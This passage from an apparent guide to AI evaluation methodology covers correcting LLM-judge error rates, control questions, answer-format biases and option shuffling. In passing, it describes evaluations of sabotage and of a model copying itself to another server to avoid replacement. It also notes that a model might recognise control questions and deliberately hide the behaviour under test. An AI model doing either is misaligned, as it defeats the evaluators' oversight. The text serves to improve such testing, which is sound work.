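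The short answers also distorted a real preference. As a judge, DeepSeek chose an answer with a bullet point over the same answer in plain text 43% of the time when the Turkish answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had 16 or more. A labelled set should therefore contain answers about as long as the real replies, or the error rates measured on it may not apply to those replies.

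### Correct the rate for the judge's errors

With s and f measured, the evaluator can estimate the true rate. If the judge received every reply properly, the observed rate from the earlier formula is

observed = sp + f(1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives observed − f = p(s − f), so

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of replies as sabotage. On answers of known quality, it caught 80% of the sabotage (s = 0.80) and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless replies (f = 0.05). The estimated true rate of sabotage is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. This is lower than 12% because the judge's false alarms outnumber the cases it missed.

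The estimate inherits the uncertainty in s and f. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where n is the number of replies that the judge scored, m₁ the number of labelled cases and m₀ the number of labelled non-cases:

variance = [observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 scored replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, their 95% interval, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from about 2% to 15%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f, so scoring more replies would hardly narrow the interval, and the money is better spent on labelling more harmless replies. Their rule for dividing 200 labels assigns about 157 to harmless replies and 43 to cases of sabotage, which would shorten the interval by about an eighth.

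### Zero flags from a judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the same judge flags none of 200 replies. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it should flag about ten even if every reply is harmless, and the probability that it flags none is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. If some replies contain sabotage, that probability is even lower, because the judge flags sabotage more often than it flags harmless replies.

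The correction then gives −0.05/0.75, or −6.7%, which is impossible as a rate. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1, as is usual, but an evaluator should first look at the figure before it is cut off. If software replaces −6.7% with 0%, the evaluator sees the result they hoped for and misses the warning.

The figure of 0.00004 treats the 5% as exact, although it is an estimate from 5 false alarms among 100 labelled replies. A fairer calculation pools those replies with the 200 real ones. If the five flags were spread at random over all 300 replies, the chance that all five would fall among the labelled ones is about 0.4%, which is still too low to ignore.

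A zero could also mean that the real replies were easier to judge than the labelled ones. To find out, the evaluator can mix the labelled set into the real replies and run the judge again. If the judge flags about 80% of the known sabotage and a few of the harmless controls, it is working, and f is probably lower for the real replies. If it flags nothing, the evaluator should look for a fault such as a truncated transcript, a changed model version or a parser that records "no flag" when it fails to parse the verdict.

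### Where the correction breaks down

The correction divides by s − f, so it becomes unstable when s and f are close. With s = 0.80, raising f from 5% to 6% lowers the estimate in the example from 9.3% to 8.1%. With s = 0.20, the same change lowers it from 46.7% to 42.9%. If s equals f, the correction has no solution.

The correction also assumes that s and f are the same for the labelled set and the real replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when two models share one set of error rates. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's, and the estimates of Gemma's lead came out as follows:

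| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared rates made the error larger and still put a narrow enough interval around it to look conclusive. Separate rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the true labels for a sample of the model's own replies and uses the judge only to adjust that average:

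estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the labels. Here the estimate got the direction right, but its interval excluded the true lead.

Lee and colleagues prefer the simpler correction because it stays unbiased when the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the real replies. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case, so it can't be used with a set built from equal numbers of passes and failures. Fiedler's results are compatible with this because they concern a different problem, in which the judge's error rates change from one model to the next. They suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Deliberately built cases are useful for finding faults, and for measuring s when the behaviour is too rare to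 appear in a random sample. For the final estimate, it is safer to also label a random sample of each model's real replies and check whether the judge makes mistakes on them at the same rates.

Fiedler recommends publishing s, f and their difference for each model, with confidence intervals. If the difference is small or varies between models, researchers should weaken the claim rather than pick the method that gives the most favourable answer.

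Labels on real replies already give an estimate of the true rate, so the judge may not be needed. Lee and colleagues compared using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly and to calibrate a judge. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect replies, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before calibrating it can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone, even if it scores unlimited replies. None of the seven judges they tested on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

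## Put control questions with known answers to the model

Once the scorer has passed its own tests, the evaluator can check the rest of the evaluation pipeline by asking the model questions with known answers. A correct reply is useful evidence only if the control question went through the same pipeline as the real items and a fault in that pipeline would have made the reply wrong.

Suppose an evaluation gives a model 200 short scenarios in which its developer plans to replace it, then asks, "Would you copy yourself to another server? Answer yes or no." The model replies "no" every time. A model that says "no" to every question in this format would produce the same result, and not every control can tell the two apart:

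| Control | Correct answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the Moon made of cheese? Answer yes or no." | No | Useless, because a model that always says "no" passes |
| "Is Paris in France? Answer yes or no." | Yes | Catches a constant "no", but not a scenario that never reached the model |
| One of the scenarios, then "Does the developer plan to replace the model on Friday? Answer yes or no." | Yes | Catches both faults |

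Four rules help in writing the set:

1. Store the controls in the same file as the real items, with the same fields, so that the same code loads, sends and scores them. In Gringras's BBQ experiment, the code dropped a separate field that held the answer options. A control with its options typed into the question itself would have passed anyway.
2. Keep the template, the generation settings and the answer format of the real items.
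3. Use content that the model certainly knows. Ask each question several times in an ordinary chat first, and drop any that the model gets wrong.
4. Spread the correct answers evenly over the options, but make sure that at least half of the controls require the answer that the headline result says never occurs. For an "always no" result, ten of 20 controls need the answer "yes". If a model never chose "Not answerable" on a three-option test, half of the controls need that option and the rest can share the other two.

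The wording of a control question shouldn't give away its answer. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can recover evidence, uses a language model to write its questions but never shows that model the correct answers. Its code also rejects any question that contains the answer.

### Keep the wording that surrounds the real question

In experiments on introspection in language models, researchers add the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread" to a model's internal activations, then ask whether the model detects an injected thought. The main result is a "yes", so the control questions need the answer "no". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found that the injection didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" to them more often.

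Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models. They first asked 20 plain questions, such as "Do you get tired?", 750 times each under injection. Before any injection, one of the models, Qwen, had answered "no" to 18 of them. Under injection, it answered "yes" less than 3% of the time on 17 of those 18 and 22.7% of the time on the other, which asked about a special interest in fruit.

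They then kept the wording of the real experiment and changed only its subject. The researcher told the model that something would happen on 50% of trials, the model replied "Ok", and the question followed as "Trial 1". At one setting, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt its hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many of the layers where the researchers injected the word, it also answered "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received a thought as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think that Qwen detects injections at some layers, because its "yes" rate there was higher for the real question than for any control. The plain questions alone would have given them little reason to doubt the other layers.

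Very easy controls can also miss a bias that affects harder questions. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured how far an injection moved the probability of "yes" on different kinds of control:

| Kind of control | Number | Example | Largest shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" or clear "yes" | 24 | "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" | under 0.2 |
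| No correct answer | 6 | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 |
| "No", but often misbelieved | 4 | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 |

The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under several of the prompts, questions about common misconceptions shifted more. Easy questions barely move because the model starts out nearly certain of the answer. If a fault multiplies the odds of "yes" by ten, a question with a 0.1% chance of "yes" rises to only 1%, while a question at 50% rises to 91%. It therefore helps to add a few questions the model is unsure about and ask each one in both the evaluation's template and a plain one. These questions have no pass mark, but a large difference between the two templates would point to a bias.

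A single control is easy to misread. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" under 12 combinations of layer and injection strength, and scored each answer as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The score averaged −0.006 and had a correlation of 0.999 with the score for the question about injected thoughts. The paper concludes that the model has no general bias towards "yes", but both figures are warning signs. If the model were detecting injections, its score on the sum shouldn't rise and fall with its score on the question about injected thoughts. By the paper's formula, a score near zero also means that the model gave "yes" and "no" about equal probability, when "no" should have been much more likely.

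### Number, pass mark and placement

With 20 balanced yes/no controls, 18 correct is a reasonable pass mark:

| What produces the replies | Expected score | Chance of 18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A sound instrument with 98% accuracy | 19.6 | 99.3% |
| A constant answer | 10 | 0% |
| Random guessing | 10 | 0.02% |
| A fault that spoils 10% of replies at random, with the rest correct | 18 | 68% |

The top figure adds the chances of no mistakes, one mistake and two mistakes:

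0.98^20 + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 + 190 × 0.02² × 0.98^18 = 0.668 + 0.272 + 0.053 = 0.993

Guessing gets at least 18 of the 20 right about 2 times in 10,000, since 211 of the 2^20 equally likely sets of answers score that high. Requiring all 20 would be too strict, because a sound instrument would then fail a third of the time.

The bottom row shows that a pass mark is a poor defence against an intermittent fault. The evaluator should therefore read the transcript of every missed control, even when the total passes. The set also has to be large enough for the fault to hit at least one control. If it affects a share r of items at random, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − r)^n with n controls, and a 95% chance requires these numbers:

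| Share of items affected | Controls needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A control question whose correct answer is "no" can't reveal a fault that turns replies into "no". If the fault affects 10% of replies, the evaluator needs 29 controls with the answer "yes" to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 58 controls if the set is split evenly between "yes" and "no".

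Faults like this occur in commercial services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Such faults may not occur at random. If a host sends every request in a session to the same faulty server, a block of controls sent in another session could miss the fault.

Some controls should run first, so that the evaluator can stop before the full run if they fail. The rest should appear at random positions among the real items. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, warns that a busy system can report success for requests it has refused for exceeding a rate limit. Twenty controls sent before the main run would miss this problem because the system wouldn't yet be under that load. Each control should have its own conversation so that it can't influence the next item, and the evaluator should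 leave the controls out of the reported average.

### Check that the model understood changed rules

Some evaluations change the rules of a familiar task, and a model can fail because it keeps using the usual ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced controls for this problem, called counterfactual comprehension checks. They gave four models 11 tasks, each in a usual and an altered form. In one altered task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62.

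The check keeps the part of the prompt that states the altered rule, but asks something much simpler. Its answer has to depend on which rule the model is using. In arithmetic, Wu and colleagues asked for the next whole number. After 8 comes 10 in base 9, but 9 in base 10. These are the results when they told the models to think step by step:

| Model | Addition in base 10 | Addition in base 9 | Check in base 9 |
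|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0% | 9.8% | 77.0% |
| Claude | 98.7% | 0.9% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2% | 0.6% | 53.5% |

GPT-4 usually understood the base, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop. The result for Claude is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues were testing whether a model carries only when base 9 requires it, so some of the check questions presumably have the same answer in both bases. A model that ignored the instruction would get those right, so Claude may have scored 47.5% without understanding base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score weakens the conclusion, but they argue that such large drops still show that the models' arithmetic is tied to base 10. That seems fair, but 0.9% is then weak evidence of how well Claude could add once it was working in base 9.

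A model that passes the control questions can still score higher on the main task with a different prompt. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples.

A model can also understand the new rule but lack some other skill that the task needs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a dispute over puzzles in which models had to continue patterns of letters. Two studies found that models did badly on variations of the original puzzles. Other researchers attributed this to the models' trouble converting letters into their positions in the alphabet. Testing only whether a model understands the rule couldn't settle the dispute, but an evaluator could add control questions that ask only for a letter's position.

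In the drawing task, Wu and colleagues put the check and the task in one prompt, so the reply being scored also showed whether the model had understood the instruction. They asked the model to draw a picture with a line along the top of the canvas and turn the whole picture upside down. If the line ended up at the bottom, the model had understood the instruction. GPT-4 sometimes moved the line correctly but left a house or penguin upright.

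*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about sentences while they also did sums, and used checks to decide which results to count. To enter the study, a model had to get at least 70% right on implausible sentences without sums, and at least 80% right on a simple set of sums while doing both tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo did not qualify. The researchers then dropped the types of sentence on which a model scored below 80% without sums. They also dropped every trial with a wrong sum, because a model that skipped the sums would be doing only one task, and every reply from which they couldn't extract an answer. These filters make the comparison cleaner, but the remaining trials may be easier than average, so it is best to report how many trials each filter removed and what the result would be without it.

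### Attention checks in surveys of people

Survey researchers hide similar controls among their real questions to find respondents who answer without reading them. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) used three kinds with 39 students. One told them to select "completely agree", another compared their stated age with their date of birth, and the third included items worded in the opposite direction. Only one failure occurred in the whole study.

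A failed control question means something different for a model than for a survey respondent. A person who fails one has probably stopped paying attention, so the researcher may discard that person's answers. A model's failures are more likely to come from the prompt, the code or a lack of ability. Discarding the failed items would hide a fault that probably affects other items.

Passing an attention check is also weak evidence that a model dealt properly with a long scenario, because a current model can easily select the option a question specifies. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites work by Westwood in which an AI program posing as a survey respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Some checks may measure an ability rather than attention. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 98% of people, but only 17% of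 AI agents, passed a check based on a video. The agents may have been unable to follow the video.

### Fifteen easy tasks that exposed broken models

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) used 15 control tasks to find model files that don't work. People who run models on their own computers usually download compressed versions, which store each weight (one of the numbers that make up the model) in about 2 to 8 bits instead of 16. Patodiya tested all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally.

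The tasks came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. In earlier tests, 23 working versions of one model family had all solved the same 39 problems, and Patodiya used the first 15 of these. Choosing easy tasks was important because 94% of sets drawn at random from all 164 problems would have flagged at least one of the 23 working versions.

A file that solved at most two tasks counted as suspect if the lightly compressed or uncompressed versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. Seven files (2.3%) met this condition. When tested on all 164 problems, six of the files solved none and the seventh solved six. They didn't crash and wrote text at normal speed. When Patodiya asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one file produced an introduction, the function's name and a description, but no working code.

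A broken harness could have caused the same zeros. The best evidence against this came from healthy siblings, which are working versions of the same model that ran through the same pipeline. The comparison led to different conclusions for different models:

| Files under test | Tasks solved, of 15 | Comparison files | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, four heavily compressed versions | 0 | The 4-bit version solved 15 | The compressed files |
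| deepseek-coder-6.7B, two versions from another site | 5 and 6 | Ollama's own versions solved 14 | A missing chat template |
| deepseek-coder-1.3B, all 12 versions | 1 to 6 | None was healthy, including the uncompressed version | Unknown |

For the 6.7B model, the comparison showed that the harness could run a working copy, but not what was wrong with the other two files. Patodiya found that they contained no chat template, so Ollama had used a generic one. With the right template, they solved 13 and 15 tasks. The 1.3B model had no working copy to compare with, so the fault could be in the files, the prompt or the model itself.

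A sibling should differ from the model under test in as few ways as possible. Otherwise, the comparison can show that a file is broken but suggest the wrong cause. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the Qwen files with another distributor's working versions and concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective. But the other distributor had also used calibration, in which sample text guides the rounding of the weights. Patodiya later rebuilt the four Qwen files from the original weights without calibration and got the same weights as Ollama's, so nothing had corrupted them. With calibration, three of the four went from solving none of the 164 problems to solving between 76 and 113.

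The controls also exposed a fault in Patodiya's own scorer, which failed every file on one of the 15 tasks. That task's tests were slow and could time out when several ran at once. When the files were scored one at a time, 275 of the 305 passed. The correction didn't change the list of suspects, because the pass marks allowed for one bad control.

The 15 tasks took a median of 30 seconds per file. Patodiya gave 49 further problems to 66 of the files that had passed, and none of those files was non-functional. But the controls can miss milder damage. One heavily compressed 1.5B model solved 13 of the 15 tasks but only 10 of the 49 further problems, while a 4-bit version of the same model solved 28 of the 49.

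### When controls pass and the real items fail

A control may be too short to reach the step that fails. For example, a one-word answer won't reach the token limit that cuts off a long chain of reasoning. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests for companies that host its open models, including competition mathematics with very long outputs, because short benchmarks can hide faults in how a host stores earlier parts of the text. Fireworks AI reports that most failures in tool calling appear only after several rounds of reasoning and tool use. The evaluator should include a few controls as long as the longest real items. One could ask the model to copy out a list of 300 numbers, and another could ask for a simple fact placed at the end of a long document. For an agent, a control could require ten easy tool calls in a row.

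Control questions should reach the model the same way as the real items, with only the content of the question changed. A control sent through a separate script or a chat window tests that script or window instead of the evaluation. The simplest way to find a difference is to log the exact text and settings of one control and one real item, then compare them line by line. The model's host can also change settings, so the log should record the settings the host used, if it reports them. Kimi found that wrong generation settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported, and its tests now check the settings before any benchmark runs.

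Models may also recognise controls as tests. A sum stands out among long scenarios about shutdown, and a model might answer it correctly while deliberately hiding its usual behaviour in the scenarios. Controls that match the real items in length, topic and style reduce this risk. The evaluator can ask another model to separate the controls from the real items, and rewrite the controls if it does so easily. Reversing the real questions or reordering their options avoids the problem, because these are still real items. Controls also can't detect a model that answers every factual question honestly and conceals only the behaviour under test, so some evaluators train a model to show that behaviour and check whether the evaluation detects it.

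## Find out whether the model gives the same answer whatever is asked

A model that answers "no" to all 200 scenarios about copying itself to another server may really be unwilling, or it may have a format reflex. Balanced control questions catch the simplest reflexes but can miss one that affects only harder questions, so the evaluator also needs tests that use the real items. In order of cost, they are:

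| Test | Extra model calls per item | If the model has a format reflex | If the model responds to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the answers | None | One answer takes far more than its share | The counts are close to what the items call for |
| Compare them with the key | None | The favourite answer is as common where it is wrong as where it is right | It is more common where it is right |
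| Reverse the question | One | The model repeats the same word | The model switches to the opposite word |
| Reorder or relabel the options | One or more | The choice stays with a position or a letter | The choice follows the text of the option |
| Remove the content | One | The counts barely change | The counts change |
| Ask for free text | Two | The verdicts differ from the one-word answers | The verdicts agree with them |

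It is worth reading a few raw replies before any of this, because a faulty extractor can turn varied replies into a single letter.

### Count the answers and compare them with the key

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that scored 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions about research papers. The score does not show how unevenly the system chose its answers, which were A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. If every letter were equally likely, counts this uneven would come up about 1.5% of the time. The system made eight mistakes, so at least 14 of its 22 Ds were correct. If the answer key used the four letters about equally, nearly all the mistakes must have been Ds.

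A lopsided count of answers proves little until the evaluator has checked the answer key, which may be lopsided too. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is an extreme case because its source file always lists the correct answer first. If a harness doesn't shuffle the options, a null agent that always picks the first one scores 100%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept the original order when it put these questions to people. They picked the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests, and the paper discusses the difference as a possible position bias. But the first option was always correct, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and nobody can tell from it whether they preferred the first option or knew the answer.

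Now suppose an evaluation has 200 yes/no items, and "no" is correct for 180 of them. A model that always says "no" gets 180 right, an accuracy of 90%. If the evaluation instead reports the share of "yes" items that the model found, the same replies score 0%. Neither figure shows that the model ignored the questions. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of item equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on items keyed "yes" + accuracy on items keyed "no") / 2

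The constant "no" gets (0% + 100%)/2, or 50%. With more than two possible answers, the evaluator averages the accuracy for each correct answer in the same way, so a constant letter on a four-option test gets 25%. Here is how different sets of replies would do on the 200 items:

| Replies | Accuracy | "Yes" items found | Balanced accuracy | Lower of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
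| Always "yes" | 10% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right on 15 of 20 "yes" items and 153 of 180 "no" items | 84% | 75% | 80% | 75% |

The model in the bottom row is clearly using the questions, yet its plain accuracy is lower than that of a constant "no".

LLM judges raise the same problem. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless replies, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that never flagged anything would have beaten both on plain accuracy, with 91.7%.

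Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because it is directly related to Youden's J, which is a judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate (s − f). J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. When two models differ in their true rates, the difference measured with the judge is the true difference multiplied by J. If a share r of the replies are format reflexes and the rest are correct, J is 1 − r. The bottom row of the table has a J of 0.6, the same as a model that answers 60% of the items correctly and the rest by reflex.

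Balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracies on the two classes, is 50% whether the model always gives the same answer or flips a coin. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a "competence floor", the lower of the two accuracies, which is 0 for a constant answer and 50% for coin flips. *CARE* (2026) uses the square root of the product of the two accuracies, which is also 0 for a constant answer.

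Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical item states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether they might be there. Only nine models had a floor above 50%, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%. Qwen3-0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing. It was right on 94% of the items that required "yes" but only 9.5% of those that required "no", because it nearly always said "yes". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results are for immediate answers.

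A low floor can also come from unreadable replies. DeepSeek-R1-7B had a floor of 0.1%, but 61.5% of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no", and the benchmark counted those as wrong. The count should list such replies in their own row.

### Reverse the question

Questions about values or intentions have no answer key, but the evaluator can still check each answer by asking the opposite question. A model that says "no" to "Would you copy yourself to another server?" should say "yes" to "Would you refuse to copy yourself to another server?" If it says "no" to both, neither answer is evidence of what it would do.

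Psychologists do this with questionnaires. An item such as "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism, because agreeing raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the two kinds of item to separate a trait from a response bias:

trait = midpoint + (average forward answer − average reverse answer) / 2

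bias = (average forward answer + average reverse answer) / 2 − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. A respondent who answers 4 to the worry item and 2 to the calm item has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with the forward items for neuroticism tended to disagree with the reverse ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave high answers to the forward items tended to give high answers to the reverse ones too. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the five traits and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items.

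Those percentages describe differences between models, so they would be high even for small biases if all 56 models had the same personality. But most of the models also scored near the midpoint on the traits, as a model that ignores the content would.

The study also shows that a high reliability score doesn't rule out a model giving the same answer to every item. Cronbach's alpha measures how well a questionnaire's items agree, and researchers often treat a value above about 0.8 as good. The models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items. When about half the items were reversed, the agreement between items fell to about zero, because the high values had come from models repeating the same answer.

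Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five versions: a neutral choice such as "Valid" or "Void", a plain yes/no question, and three that began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". In English, the plain yes/no version produced 31% to 203% more negative answers than the neutral one. Braun also counted more "no" answers in the "disagree" version for four of the five models, and concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

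The "disagree" result depends on a questionable baseline. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "Void", or its equivalent, in the neutral version. But a model that doesn't disagree that a clause is valid thinks the clause is valid, so the right comparison is with "Valid". All five models said "no" less often than that. Braun's published counts also allow a direct comparison of "Do you agree" with "Do you disagree". A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of the two, which over the English questions makes 3,394 times in all:

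| Model | "No" to "Do you agree" | "No" to "Do you disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the totals are well below 3,394, so on this comparison those models lean towards "yes", while GPT-4o hardly leans either way. The counts show that wording changes the answers, but not that models generally lean towards "no".

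The reversed question must also have only one reading, so "Is it incorrect that…?" is better than "Is it not correct that…?", which can sound like an invitation to agree. Hasan and colleagues found an average accuracy of 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. A model that answers "yes" to the ambiguous form may have understood it as most people would, so the evaluator shouldn't treat that answer as a sign that the model says "yes" whatever is asked. Adding a tag such as "right?" is also risky, because its effect can depend on how the question is worded. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, a tag shifted the result for Claude Opus 4.7 by 4 points or less under two wordings of a question and by 43 points under a third.

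### Separate the word, its position and the verdict

If reversing a question exposes an inconsistency, the cause is still unclear. A model could favor "yes" because of the word itself, because it comes first in "Answer yes or no", or because it accepts whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these three factors independently in 1.35 million trials, with ten models in 23 configurations and 20 moral dilemmas.

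Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, and printed either "yes" or "no" first. For each printed order, let d be the probability that the model favours the action when "yes" is the way to say so, minus the probability when "no" is. A consistent model has a d of 0, and one that always says "no" has a d of −1. Two short formulas then separate the pull of the word from the pull of the position:

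word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 when "yes" was listed first. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, so the bias was mostly toward the word "no" and partly toward the last option listed.

These formulas can't separate the word "yes" from accepting a proposal, because the two always go together. Huang therefore also used neutral labels such as A and B and varied which one meant acceptance. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a d of only −0.08 on the yes/no questions, but a bias of +0.42 towards accepting with the neutral labels. An evaluator who had only reversed the yes/no questions would have passed this model. A bias towards accepting and a bias towards the word "no" can cancel out in a yes/no question and reappear in another format.

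The choice of items also matters, because a model with a firm view of a dilemma gave consistent answers in every format, and the biases appeared where it was undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so its small bias is good evidence that the format didn't sway it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was undecided on only three dilemmas, so the test could hardly have shown a larger one.

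### Which way the bias runs, and whether newer models have it

The four studies give different answers:

| Study | Direction | Larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | Towards "no" in English, on Braun's own baseline | No consistent improvement with size |
| Hasan and colleagues | Depends on the model | Less bias on average in three model families, more in a fourth |
| Meyer and colleagues | Both ways | Slightly less bias in larger models, and less in proprietary ones |
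| Huang | Depends on the model and on the source of the bias | Neither size nor release date predicts it |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Meyer and colleagues estimated one overall bias per model, so a model whose component biases cancel out looks unbiased on their measure. Huang measured the components separately and found that some of the newest models had large ones. These two results are compatible if newer models have smaller overall biases but not smaller components.

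Reasoning settings also affect the bias. With substantial reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's d moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind. Without reasoning, Opus 5 favoured particular words, positions and labels. A low reasoning setting may have no effect. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 at its low setting produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls. These differences make it unsafe to correct a score with a published bias figure, so the evaluator has to measure the bias with the same model, settings and question format as in the evaluation.

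### Reorder and relabel the options

On a multiple-choice test, a model may be biased toward a letter or a position. Moving the texts of the options while keeping the letters in order can expose a bias but can't show which kind it is, because A is still first. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that the letters have to move relative to the positions. The nitrogen item could be printed as "C. Oxygen. B. Nitrogen. A. Argon. D. Carbon dioxide." A model biased toward the letter A picks argon, one biased toward the first position picks oxygen, and one that can answer the question picks nitrogen.

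Reducing the bias does not require identifying it. *PageRecall* asked each question in three arrangements and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, although only two answers changed.

To test whether the order of the answer options affects the score, the evaluator can shuffle them once and compare the two runs item by item. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which counts only the items that were right in one run and wrong in the other. Suppose 12 items were right only in the original order and 3 only after shuffling. If the order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

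A single shuffle may understate the effect, since some correct answers land in positions the model tends to choose. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved all the correct answers to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and its MMLU score fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Claude 3 Haiku is an old model, and the scores of current models may fall less.

Shuffling can itself introduce a fault. In another experiment by Jeong and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on the original items, 67.1% without letters and 64.6% with the options shuffled, but 23.8% with both changes together. They conclude that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. But a drop to the level of random guessing is surprising when each change alone lowered the score by 3 points or less. A scorer that still used the old positions after the shuffle would give about 25% however good the model was. Before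 trusting such a drop, the evaluator should run the reference answers through the shuffled version.

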